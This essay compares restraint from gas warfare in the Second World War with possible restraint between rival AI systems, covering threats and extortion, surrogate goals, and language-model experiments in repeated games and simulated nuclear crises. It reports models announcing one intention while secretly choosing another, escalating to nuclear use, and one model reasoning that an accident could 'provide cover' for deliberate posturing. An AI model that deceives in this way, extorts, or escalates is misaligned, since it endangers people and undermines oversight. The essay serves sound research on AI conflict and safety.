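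The main objection to the taboo explanation is that governments planned gas attacks freely. Marion Girard Dorsey's *Holding Their Breath* (2023), a book on Britain, the United States and Canada, makes this point using archives from several countries. According to the publisher's summary, experts and ordinary people "did not view chemical warfare as obsolete or taboo". Richard Overy's review in EuropeNow describes officials who generally abhorred gas but thought necessity might justify it. He believes Britain and the United States hesitated partly because of world opinion, but might have used gas if they had thought it necessary.

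Overy also criticizes Dorsey's book for having little on what the Axis governments planned or thought. That is a serious gap for anyone trying to explain German restraint. Legro writes that Germany's army and its chemists "had no qualms" about gas. Italy and Japan used gas despite the stigma.

Price does not claim that the taboo was strong enough on its own to prevent gas warfare. He asks whether Britain would have used gas against an invasion in 1940, and whether the United States would have used it if the Pacific war had lasted another year or two. But law and stigma may have mattered earlier, when governments were deciding what to build. In a note to *A genealogy of the chemical weapons taboo*, Price (1995) cites a study by Fischer and Wirth to support the view that Germany gave chemical weapons low priority partly because of legal restraints. If so, the treaty contributed to the shortages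 that Ambros reported in 1943.

The taboo was also partly a result of wartime restraint. Price reports that at a US Senate hearing on Iraq in 1990, someone remarked that chemical weapons must be reprehensible, since even Hitler had not used them, and that nobody present knew why he had not. Governments that have refrained from using gas since 1945 may have been following the wartime precedent, so their behaviour is poor evidence of how strong the taboo was in 1940.

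### Hitler's gassing and Roosevelt's veto

On the night of 13–14 October 1918, mustard gas near Ypres partly blinded Hitler and several other soldiers. They escaped by clinging to one another and following a comrade who could see a little better. Hitler was in hospital in Pomerania when he learned that Germany had surrendered.

*The Nazis Developed Sarin Gas During WWII* (Pruitt, 2017) finds little or no solid evidence linking Hitler's later restraint to the night he was gassed in the First World War, though some historians have made the connection. Pruitt takes the episode from Ian Kershaw's biography. The British strategist B. H. Liddell Hart was also gassed in that war, yet he later recommended gas as more humane than conventional weapons.

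The evidence that Hitler disliked gas, whatever the cause, is slightly better. The American official history lists his antipathy as a constant influence on German policy, which agrees with Ambros's impression. But in 1944 Hitler refused to stop the production of nerve agents. The gas chambers also rule out a moral horror of killing people with gas, though he might still have feared its use on the battlefield.

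Roosevelt's aversion is much easier to document. In 1937 he vetoed a bill to rename the Chemical Warfare Service the Chemical Corps, writing that the use of chemicals in war was "inhuman and contrary to what modern civilization should stand for". The service got its new name in 1946, the year after he died. Fear of reprisal cannot explain the veto, because a change of name would not have led an enemy to retaliate. The official history attributes American policy on gas largely to his feelings.

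Roosevelt had also condemned the bombing of civilians in 1939, but he was still president when American bombers burned Tokyo in March 1945. His dislike of a method did not always stop his government from using it. Churchill did not share Roosevelt's dislike of gas, but Britain still did not use it.

### Comparing the explanations

The table gives a rough judgment of how well each explanation fits what governments did. The "usefulness" explanation is that governments use a weapon when they expect it to work, leaving aside any reprisal.

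| Case | Usefulness | Unreadiness | Taboo | Leader's aversion | Fear of reprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy and Japan gas weaker opponents | Yes | Partly | No | No | Yes |
| Britain prepares to use gas first, 1940 | Yes | No | No | Yes | Partly |
| Germany does not gas the Normandy beaches | No | Partly | No | Unclear | Yes |
| The United States does not gas Japan, 1945 | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
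| Limits on bombing cities collapse | Yes | No | Partly | No | Partly |

A weapon's limited usefulness and the fear of reprisal are the explanations for restraint that fit the most cases, but they fail in different cases. The Normandy beaches were an attractive target for gas, so German restraint there is hard to explain without the Allied threat to German cities. By the summer of 1945 the United States had little to fear from Japanese gas, so its restraint must have had other causes.

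City bombing is a problem for explanations that rely only on fear of reprisal. Overy asks in EuropeNow why, if the danger of reprisal kept gas out of the war, it did not also keep bombers away from cities. Part of the answer is that British leaders expected enough from bombing to accept German bombs in return. Nobody had expected as much from gas for as long.

### How several weak causes could be enough

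The explanations are not exclusive, and the model from *The Evolution of Cooperation* shows how they could combine. Take the standard payoffs and a 90 per cent chance each month that the war will continue. A government tempted to use gas will hold back only if it thinks the chance of retaliation is at least 56 per cent. Now suppose that public outrage would take half a point off what it gains from using gas alone, and that contaminated ground would take off a whole point by slowing its troops:

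| Drawbacks of using gas | Payoff for using gas alone (T) | Chance of retaliation needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 56% |
| Public outrage | 4.5 | 48% |
| Slower troops | 4 | 37% |
| Both | 3.5 | 22% |

If the government puts the chance of retaliation at 30 per cent, it will hold back only if using gas would also cause public outrage and contaminate the ground. It would use gas if the threat, the outrage or the contamination were absent, so none of the three is the main cause of restraint. A historian who showed that the government worried about public opinion would not have refuted a colleague who showed that it feared reprisal.

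Something similar happened in the United States in 1945, except that the causes of restraint weakened one after another. Roosevelt's death, Germany's surrender and the shift in public opinion each removed part of the case against gas. Roosevelt's promise, the problem of supply and officers' doubts about gas's usefulness remained, and together they were enough to prevent its use until Japan surrendered.

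## Reciprocal non-use of punishment between AI systems: the idea and the experiments

Two AI systems that work for rival companies or governments could each acquire the means to harm something that the other system or its principal (the person or organisation it acts for) values. Reciprocal non-use of punishment would be a restraint like the one on gas, with each system refraining from punishment for as long as the other does. Punishment here means harm that one system inflicts or threatens because another system or its principal does not want it to happen. The two would go on competing in other ways, as Britain and Germany went on fighting without gas.

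Applying the wartime pattern to AI systems is an inference. Researchers who study conflict between such systems have mostly looked for ways to bind them or to change their goals. But the research agenda *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) suggested studying past threats, including nuclear deterrence, hostage-taking and extortion rackets. Clifton was unsure how much such cases would reveal about very powerful AI, and thought they might be most relevant where humans still help make the decisions.

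### Why threats between AI systems could be so harmful

Clifton worries that the losses from failed bargaining may grow massively as the parties become more capable. Baumann (2017), in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, counts threats among the important sources of s-risks, or risks of suffering on a vast scale. An AI system that controls valuable resources would be worth extorting. If it had also learned what its principal cares about, another system could threaten to do whatever would violate those preferences most, such as killing people.

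In a simple example from Clifton, a target that gives in to a threat loses 5 and the threatener gains 5. If the target refuses and the threatener carries out the threat, the target loses 10 and the threatener loses 2. In a single encounter the threat looks empty, because the threatener would lose 2 and gain nothing by carrying it out. But it might carry it out anyway to protect its reputation, or because it committed itself in advance.

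AI systems might be unusually good at binding themselves, for example by handing a decision to another system that must follow fixed instructions. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that works on preventing conflict between AI systems, describes in a research agenda how this could go wrong. Suppose two AIs dispute a resource, and each locks its successor into demanding 60 per cent of it. If neither can check the other's commitment until both are made, their demands add up to 120 per cent and neither can back down.

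Retaliation could in principle prevent such threats. Suppose that each of two systems can threaten the other in every round, that each gives in half the time, and that a threatener always punishes a refusal. With Clifton's payoffs, a system that threatens alone gains 1.5 on average, and its victim loses 7.5. If both threaten, each loses 6, and if neither does, both get 0. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and under permanent retaliation the condition for restraint is

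w ≥ (1.5 − 0)/(1.5 + 6) = 0.2

The threshold is well below the 0.5 in Axelrod's example because threats hurt the victim much more than they help the threatener. But the calculation assumes that the victim knows who threatened it and can still reply.

### Refusing threats, binding agreements and surrogate goals

A system could instead refuse to give in to any threat, and it could adopt this policy without anyone else's agreement. In Clifton's example, threatening pays only if the target gives in more than two times in seven, so threatening a target known never to give in would not pay. Baumann warns, however, that threateners might punish a system for adopting this policy, to discourage others, and that the punishment would harm what the system really values. Reciprocal non-use restricts making threats and doing harm, and only while the other side observes the same limit. It leaves open whether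 a system should give in to threats.

A binding treaty is different again, because it takes away the freedom to attack. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) imagine two countries that both want an oil-rich desert. Each lets a representative decide whether to send the army to seize the desert or keep the army at home for defence. If both invade, they go to war and each loses 3. If only one invades, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If neither invades, each gets 1.

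Oesterheld and Conitzer propose that the countries tell their representatives to raise no army, to make any demand through an unarmed leader, and to treat a clash between two such demands as if it were as bad as war. The representatives should then bargain as they would have with armies, but a failure to agree does no real damage. If each side would have invaded a quarter of the time, war would have broken out one time in 16. Avoiding it raises each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1.

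Each country's instructions have to be visible, binding and conditional on the other giving the same ones. Otherwise one country could send an army against an unarmed neighbour. Britain and Germany had no such guarantee about gas, and each could have used it at any time during the war.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, describe something closer to the wartime case, which they call disarmament. A player promises not to take certain actions, and the other players can detect a violation by watching the game. The 1939 promises not to use gas were much like this, although no outside authority enforced them.

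A surrogate goal is an extra goal given to an agent so that threats target something harmless instead of what its principal cares about. In Baumann's example, Alice fears death threats, so she comes to care even more about stopping anyone from making a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. An extortionist should then threaten to make the sphere. Alice may still hand over her money, but if she refuses, the only result is a harmless sphere.

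With Clifton's payoffs and a target that gives in to half of all threats, a surrogate goal would cut the principal's average loss per threat from 7.5 to 2.5. The threatener still gains 1.5, so it has no new reason to punish the change. One side can adopt a surrogate goal alone, but the threatener has to believe that the agent really cares about it. Baumann adds in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that neither side may know exactly how attractive each threat is to the other.

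Two rivals could combine surrogate goals with reciprocal non-use, though this might weaken deterrence. If both had surrogate goals and their principals decided whether to make threats, retaliation would harm the principals less, and the threshold for w would rise from 0.2 to 0.6. If the AI systems decided instead, the threshold would stay at 0.2, because they would care about the surrogate goal as much as the original one.

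### Testing surrogate goals in language models

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tried to give surrogate goals to language models, which run many AI agents. They wrote 101 scenarios with the help of OpenAI's GPT-4 and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company presses a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory. In the ordinary version, the company threatens to spread damaging rumours about him. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. The method succeeds if the model gives in to the money-burning threat as often as it originally gave in to the ordinary one.

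The simplest of the four methods was a prompt that explained the surrogate goal. Another was fine-tuning, or further training on examples. In the third, the model first judged whether a scenario contained a surrogate threat, then rewrote that threat as an ordinary one, and finally responded to the rewritten version in a fresh conversation. The fourth was the same, except that a fine-tuned model did the rewriting.

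Fine-tuning reproduced the original responses most closely. The three-step method was nearly as close, and the simple prompt did much worse. However, GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, refused so many rewriting requests that the researchers had results for only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

A surrogate goal could also distort decisions that have nothing to do with threats. An agent that hates to see money burned might, for example, waste resources campaigning against an artist who burns banknotes. Oesterheld and colleagues tested this on 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody was making a threat:

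| Method | Approximate change in the model's decisions |
|---|---|
| Three steps | 1–5% at most, depending on the model |
| Simple prompt, with written reasoning | A little over 5% |
| Fine-tuning | 9% |
| Simple prompt, without written reasoning | Over 10% |

The three-step method does best here because it changes the model's behaviour only when it detects a surrogate threat. An error of a few per cent would still be noticeable in an agent that makes thousands of decisions.

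The models were old when the study appeared. Oesterheld and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 in April 2024, two years before the study came out, and their other models included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. A newer model might understand surrogate goals better from a simple prompt.

Another limitation, which depends less on age, is that nobody in the experiment was actually making threats. The model read a description of a threat and chose whether to give in. The results therefore show that a target can treat the two threats alike, but not that a real extortionist would believe this and switch to the harmless one.

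In early trials, even strong models often gave in as readily to pointless threats, such as a threat to spend money on baking pineapple pizzas, as to serious ones. An agent that does this invites more pointless threats, whatever its other goals are. Other models seemed inclined never to give in. Oesterheld and colleagues had to rewrite their prompts to get more varied and sensible behaviour.

### Retaliation in repeated games

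Several researchers have put language models into the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran seven tournaments in which models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic played against classic strategies, making almost 32,000 decisions. They set the chance that a match would end after each round at 10, 25 or 75 per cent. With Axelrod's payoffs, the threat of permanent retaliation is strong enough to sustain cooperation at 10 and 25 per cent but not at 75.

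The models' written reasoning took account of the time remaining and the opponent's strategy. Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against those that attacked it. OpenAI's models kept cooperating even with hostile opponents, which badly hurt their results, and Anthropic's Claude was more flexible. These results show that language models can base their moves on what an opponent does, as reciprocal restraint requires, but also that some of them retaliate too little to deter anyone.

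Other studies give reasons for caution about inferring motives from such games. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025), which used Axelrod's payoffs and repeated each pairing 20 times to allow for randomness, notes that the wording of the instructions heavily influences how a model plays. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that differences in cooperation persist across companies and generations of models. The models in that study knew that their Prisoner's Dilemma would last exactly 10 rounds. Neither side can retaliate after a known last round, so the threat of retaliation gives no reason to cooperate in that round or, by the same reasoning, in any earlier one. Any cooperation in those games therefore probably had another cause.

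Restraint may also be hard to rebuild once it breaks down. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which both people and language models struggled to restore trust after a betrayal. If that holds outside games, one accident could do lasting damage to trust between AI systems.

### Simulated nuclear crises

Simulated wars are closer to the wartime cases because the players can threaten and misread each other. In an early example, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, run imaginary countries. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five escalated at first, though peaceful actions were more common than violent ones. Most of the models occasionally took extreme steps, including nuclear attacks.

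*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 available actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. Opponents reduced their level of violence after only 25 per cent of nuclear threats and attacks. The models never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when they were losing.

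The effect of deadlines on GPT-5.2 fits the model of retaliation. In games without a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17 per cent of the time. When it knew which turn would be the last, it used them in every game, and its win rate rose from zero to 75 per cent. But Claude escalated to about the same level with or without a deadline. The deadlines also came with different scenarios, so Payne could not completely separate the effects of the two.

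GPT-5.2's failures in the open-ended games resemble a failure of deterrence. Its opponents rated it highly credible, but they believed it would hold back, so they escalated. When GPT-5.2 played against itself in a dispute over an alliance, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns, although one of them was slowly losing territory. This was the closest any of these games came to lasting mutual restraint. When Claude played against itself, it crossed the nuclear threshold by turn 4 and the game ended in seven turns, but the scenario was different, so the comparison is only suggestive.

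Payne's simulation also included accidents. It occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more violent one and told only that player. Accidents occurred in 86 per cent of the games and caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars. GPT-5.2 had chosen a slightly less extreme action in one of these and a considerably less extreme action in the other. In another game, Claude reasoned that its own accident might "provide cover" for deliberate nuclear posturing. In 1939 a German naval officer similarly proposed that submarine captains record deliberate attacks as mistakes.

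The design encouraged aggression in some ways. In one scenario, a player was told that its opportunity might not come again, and Claude repeatedly cited this as a reason to press its advantage. Every game also ended with a winner and a loser, and Axelrod's reasoning about retaliation does not apply to players who care only about winning.

### A much lower rate of nuclear use

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked for single decisions instead of staging whole crises and got apparently opposite results. They gave eight models 151 expert-written scenarios, with different countries and wordings, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time, but the models chose nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent of answers.

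Part of the gap arises because Payne's 95 per cent is a share of whole games, not of individual choices. An average game had about 16 turns and therefore about 31 choices. Even if each choice had only an independent 2 per cent chance of being a nuclear attack, about 47 per cent of games would include at least one. The rest of the gap presumably comes from differences in the models and scenarios, and from whether there was an opponent that fought back. A low rate of attack per decision is not very reassuring when systems deal with each other continually.

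The answers in the benchmark were also unstable. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and a model gave the same answer all five times for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. For 24 per cent, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An enemy would find it hard to predict an adviser whose recommendation changes when someone asks again. Models also chose a nuclear threat or attack 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea, but 10 per cent when advising the United States, though some of this difference may reflect the countries' real policies.

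Models often declined to cooperate on arms control when they could only accept or refuse. When Jensen and colleagues repeated some of the questions with the extra option "None of the above", the models chose it in 14 of 24 arms-control answers, and in all 14 they proposed cooperating on conditions. In this small test, the models often preferred, at least in their written answers, a conditional promise of the kind governments made in 1939.

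### From games to deployed systems

A single game can show that a model is capable of something, such as bluffing or exploiting an accident, and changing one feature at a time can show what its behaviour depends on, but neither gives a reliable estimate of how often a deployed system would do the same. A company or government would add its own instructions, documents, tools and human supervisors, and Jensen and colleagues recommend testing each system separately. The Center on Long-Term Risk is unsure how well evidence from current models will apply to future ones.

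The stakes also differ. A model that loses a simulated war loses nothing outside the game, and its decisions harm no real principal. This could make it more reckless than a deployed system, but a deployed system might face stronger pressure to win than any prompt creates.

Payne's games are also weak evidence about whether the threat of retaliation restrains a model, because both sides had nuclear weapons in every game. It would be more informative to run the same scenarios against an opponent that could not retaliate and compare the results, just as it is informative to compare Japan's use of gas against China with its restraint toward the United States.

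## Where the wartime comparison fails for AI systems

Until someone runs such experiments, the hope that rival AI systems could refrain from punishing each other rests mostly on precedent. In steps, the argument is:

1. Britain, Germany, the United States and the Soviet Union were in a bitter war and had large stocks of gas, but did not use it in battle against one another.
2. They held back at least partly because each side could have hurt the other in return.
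3. Rival AI systems will also be able to hurt things that the other side values.
4. The conditions that made reprisal a useful threat in the war will also hold between AI systems.
5. So rival AI systems could refrain from punishing each other even while they remain rivals.

Historians disagree about how much the fear of reprisal mattered, but few would say it did not matter at all. It is much more doubtful that the same conditions will hold between AI systems.

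Two works use some of the same history. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) compared attempts to restrict weapons from the crossbow to cluster munitions to draw lessons for military AI. They concluded that armies at war hold back because they fear enemy reprisal, not international condemnation, but they are more confident of this than the record allows. They write that Hitler at first avoided bombing British cities because he feared retaliation against German cities, but he also had little to gain from bombing them at that stage. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Goldstein applied theories about the causes of war to a conflict between AI systems and people.

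Neither work is about two AI systems threatening each other. Extending their arguments to that case is an inference, and so is the comparison with gas.

### Losing the ability to answer

The balance of air power between Germany and the Allies took years to shift. Goldstein expects AI capabilities to change faster, because more data and computing power bring steady gains, some abilities appear suddenly, and AI systems can help build better AI systems.

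A side that is falling behind may do best to attack early. In the bargaining model Goldstein uses, war is a lottery that destroys part of the prize. Suppose two sides dispute a resource worth 1 point a year, and a war would permanently destroy a fifth of it. One side has an even chance of winning a war this year, but only one chance in ten from next year on. Fighting now is worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 a year, or 1.2 over three years. If it waits, its rival will later need to offer only what that side could expect to win by fighting at that point, 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 a year. Even if the rival hands over the whole resource this year, peace is worth only 1 + 0.08 + 0.08 = 1.16 over the same three years. The rival could promise more, but nothing would make it keep the promise once it was stronger.

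Axelrod's model implies a similar problem. If both sides can foresee when one of them will no longer need to fear retaliation, the threat of retaliation cannot sustain restraint even before then, just as it cannot when both players know which round of a repeated game will be the last.

A weaker side can still secure restraint if its means of reprisal would survive an attack and could do the attacker more harm than the attack was worth. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* similarly argues that AI's effect on stability between nuclear powers will fundamentally depend on second-strike capabilities, the ability to hit back after absorbing an attack. A weaker AI system with copies in several places might keep such an ability for some time. Goldstein proposes limiting how fast AI capabilities grow, and in particular how far AI systems can improve other AI systems. If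 such limits fail, the better precedents are Ethiopia and China, which were attacked with gas and could not retaliate in kind.

### No matching harm

A country that suffered a gas attack could reply with gas, and both sides would understand the reply. Goldstein points out that Tit for Tat needs this kind of symmetry. AI systems may have no civilians, cities or territory, and biological weapons might not affect them, so people might have no AI target they could offer to spare in return for the safety of their own cities.

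Goldstein treats the choice between limited and total war as a Stag Hunt. Each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. If only one side limits it, that side gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. With these payoffs, a side should limit the war only if it thinks its enemy is at least 50 per cent likely to do the same. Familiar limits such as "no gas" make it easier for each side to be that confident, and Goldstein fears that a war between AI systems and people would have no such limits.

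Two AI systems might value very different things, even though they would have more in common with each other than with people. Both would depend on data centres, for example, and both might have human principals. But losing a data centre could ruin one system and barely affect another that had copies elsewhere.

Reprisals can deter an attack without matching its harm, as long as they hurt the attacker enough. But retaliation in kind helps enemies agree on when they are even, which Britain and Germany never managed over bombing. Goldstein suggests publishing "price lists" of reprisals in advance, an idea from a 1955 article by the physicist Leo Szilard. A list might match each human city with a particular cluster of computers. Rival AI systems could draw up similar lists for each other, though an extortionist could also use a list of what a system would most hate to lose.

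The limit would also be hard to define. Scharre and Lamberth write that "no AI" lacks the clarity of "no gas", and compare it to a promise in the late nineteenth century not to use industrial technology in war. They think agreements on particular military uses of AI are more realistic. "No punishment" is narrower than "no AI", but whether an act counts as punishment still depends on its motive. An AI system that cuts off a rival's supplies may be punishing the rival, or it may be buying the supplies for its own use.

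AI systems that share a goal may still follow different rules for reaching it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes an experiment with two copies of GPT-3.5, one trained to pull over to the right for emergency vehicles, as in the United States, and the other to the left, as in India. Together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while copies without this training failed in only two. AI systems that could talk beforehand should be able to solve this problem easily. Agreeing on what counts as a threat would be harder, because each would favor a definition that suited it.

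### Attacks without a return address

Governments in the war sometimes doubted that an attack had used gas, but they rarely had more than one suspect. An attack on a computer network may have many suspects, and the victim may not even notice it. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, distinguish three kinds of error and give real examples of each:

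- **False alarm.** In 2018 the Democratic Party's national committee reported an apparent Russian attempt to break into its voter database. It was a test by hackers whom the party's Michigan branch had hired.
- **Failure to detect.** For more than a year, the Stuxnet worm damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site while the Iranians blamed faulty parts, incompetence or sabotage by their own people.
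- **Misidentification.** In 1998 the United States at first blamed Iraq for attacks on military computers and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the attacks seemed to come from. The attackers were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

Baliga and colleagues also show that one aggressive attacker makes the others bolder. Suppose an attack leaves no clues, and each of ten actors has a 10 per cent chance of being the culprit. If one of them becomes five times as active, its chance rises to 36 per cent, and that of each of the others falls to 7 per cent. The others now have less to fear from attacking, and they can also imitate the chief suspect. According to American officials, Russian military intelligence did this when it attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics through North Korean internet addresses.

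Better attribution can sometimes weaken deterrence. In Baliga and colleagues' model, reducing false alarms strengthens deterrence, but detecting more attacks whose perpetrators are hard to identify can weaken it. Insisting on too much certainty before retaliating can also weaken it, a problem Churchill faced when he had to decide how much proof of a gas attack to demand.

However, deterrence can work even when retaliation is quite uncertain. If each round has a 90 per cent chance of being followed by another, a 22 per cent chance of retaliation is enough to deter in Clifton's example of threats between AI systems, compared with 56 per cent under Axelrod's standard payoffs.

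In theory, AI systems could also inspect each other in a way that governments could not, by reading each other's code or running copies of each other to see how they would respond to a threat. *Multi-Agent Risks* notes that this kind of transparency has no practical applications yet. A rival would also need proof that the code it had inspected was the code in use. Scharre and Lamberth warn that a government could pass an inspection and then update its software as soon as the inspectors left. They suggest limiting things that are easier to see or control, such as the size of drones, the way autonomous ships behave near other vessels, or the supply of advanced chips. But none of these limits would reveal whether a system was secretly willing to make threats.

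### Decisions in seconds

The German army had time to investigate the gas at Jasło, and Hitler ignored British raids for months. AI systems may leave much less time to reconsider. The American research organisation RAND ran a wargame with autonomous weapons for its 2020 report *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, and found that their speed led to unintended escalation. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes the worry that such weapons could cause "flash wars".

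The name recalls the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American shares lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. According to *Multi-Agent Risks*, automated trading probably did not cause the crash but made it worse. The same work gives a military example from Iraq in 2003, when an automated American missile defence system shot down a British aircraft and killed both people aboard. The operators had one minute to override the system, but they trusted it.

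Speed also creates more opportunities for accidents. Suppose two AI systems each make 1,000 decisions a day that affect the other, and each decision has a one-in-a-million chance of looking like an attack. If each system answers any apparent attack with permanent retaliation, the chance that restraint fails within a year is about 52 per cent.

Designers could build in delays. During the flash crash, an exchange's automatic safeguard briefly halted some trading, and *Multi-Agent Risks* suggests similar enforced pauses for other important systems. Two rivals could, for example, agree to wait a day before any reprisal and use the time to exchange evidence. But a rival can safely wait only if its ability to retaliate would survive another attack.

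Speed can also help, because AI systems could investigate an accident within seconds, while British and German commanders often had to wait for their crews to return. *Multi-Agent Risks* also suggests that sufficiently robust AI systems might make fewer of the errors of judgment that worsen human conflicts, since they could weigh more information and better estimate their own uncertainty. RAND, however, expects machines to be worse than people at understanding human signals, especially signals of de-escalation. Both could be right if AI systems understand each other better than they understand people.

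### Threats that nobody can withdraw

Roosevelt threatened Japan with gas and then let the threat lapse, but an AI system might bind itself to carry out a threat whatever happened. That would make deterrence more credible but also more dangerous. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", to guarantee a nuclear launch if an attack incapacitated its leaders. People would have had little chance to stop the system once it was triggered.

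*Multi-Agent Risks* points out that such a commitment may be credible only if people cannot intervene, which is a reason to hand the decision to a machine. The ability to make binding commitments would also help extortionists, since their victims could no longer hope the threat was a bluff. If committing first is an advantage, rivals may rush to do it before thinking through the consequences.

An AI system that can bind itself to carry out a threat could also bind itself not to make one. In 1939 Britain and Germany could only promise not to use gas first, and each had to allow that the other might be lying. Two AI systems might be able to prove to each other that each would refrain as long as the other did. This may be their greatest advantage over the wartime governments, but like a binding threat, it depends on a kind of code inspection that nobody has yet made practical.

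Commitments can also be designed more carefully than Perimeter was. Baliga and colleagues find that a defender does better by committing in advance, but not by promising harsher retaliation for everything. It may be best to retaliate less when it is especially unclear who attacked. If a threat goes wrong, surrogate goals could limit the damage, provided the threatener believed they were real.

### Too many actors

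Only a few governments had to refrain from using gas in the Second World War, and most of them kept it under tight central control. Scharre and Lamberth think restraint is easier with fewer parties, but expect many actors to have military AI because the technology has so many civilian uses. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) adds that advanced AI could make coercion and extortion easier. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) examines proposals for states to deter each other from dangerous AI projects and warns that there is always "someone who doesn't get the word".

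If each of four actors has a 1 per cent chance of breaking a limit in a year, the limit has a 96 per cent chance of surviving the year. With 100 such actors, the chance is 37 per cent. Some attackers might also have nothing to lose. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises in which participants playing senior American officials had to respond to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Officials would have little to threaten if an agent had no principal and no property it valued.

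But a breach by one small actor need not end restraint among the others. The strongest systems could still observe a limit among themselves, much as the great powers did while Italy and Japan used gas elsewhere. Restricting advanced chips might also hold down the number of dangerous systems, and Scharre and Lamberth note that a few companies and countries control important parts of the supply chain.

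Copies of the same system are less of a problem than an equal number of unrelated systems if the copies reason alike. Some decision theorists argue that an agent facing a near-copy of itself in a single Prisoner's Dilemma should cooperate, because the copy will probably make the same choice. This argument would support restraint even without the threat of reprisal, but other theorists reject it. But similar systems can also make the same mistake at the same time. *Multi-Agent Risks* warns that this could become a serious danger if a few models make the decisions for a vast number of agents.

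### No reluctant staff

Churchill's planners talked him out of using gas in July 1944, and Speer said that German officials quietly obstructed Hitler's demolition orders. An AI system that makes and carries out its own decisions would have no staff to object or delay. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* lists the loss of such human "firebreaks" among the risks of using AI in nuclear forces.

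AI systems may also lack the feelings that make people hesitate. Payne suggests that the models in the simulated nuclear crises escalated readily partly because they could not feel the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. The models did treat all-out nuclear war as a catastrophe, so they had some limit, but it was not the one people have kept since 1945, which is not to use nuclear weapons in war at all.

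Human organisations did not always favour restraint. Dill and Marshall both proposed using gas, and Britain's air force pressed for wider bombing partly because it believed bombing was effective. An AI system without a service to promote or a career to protect might judge such proposals more soberly.

Designers could also build in some reluctance to punish, for example by requiring a person or a separate AI system to approve any punishment. But the shooting down of the aircraft over Iraq suggests that people may simply approve what the machine recommends. Competition would also discourage designers from adding such checks. *Against racing to AGI* argues that states that rely on deterrence need AI systems that strongly favour their own side, and that a system that must prevail over a powerful enemy has more reason to seek power. It adds that states would probably train their systems to favour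 their own interests anyway, so it is unclear how much worse deterrence would make the problem.
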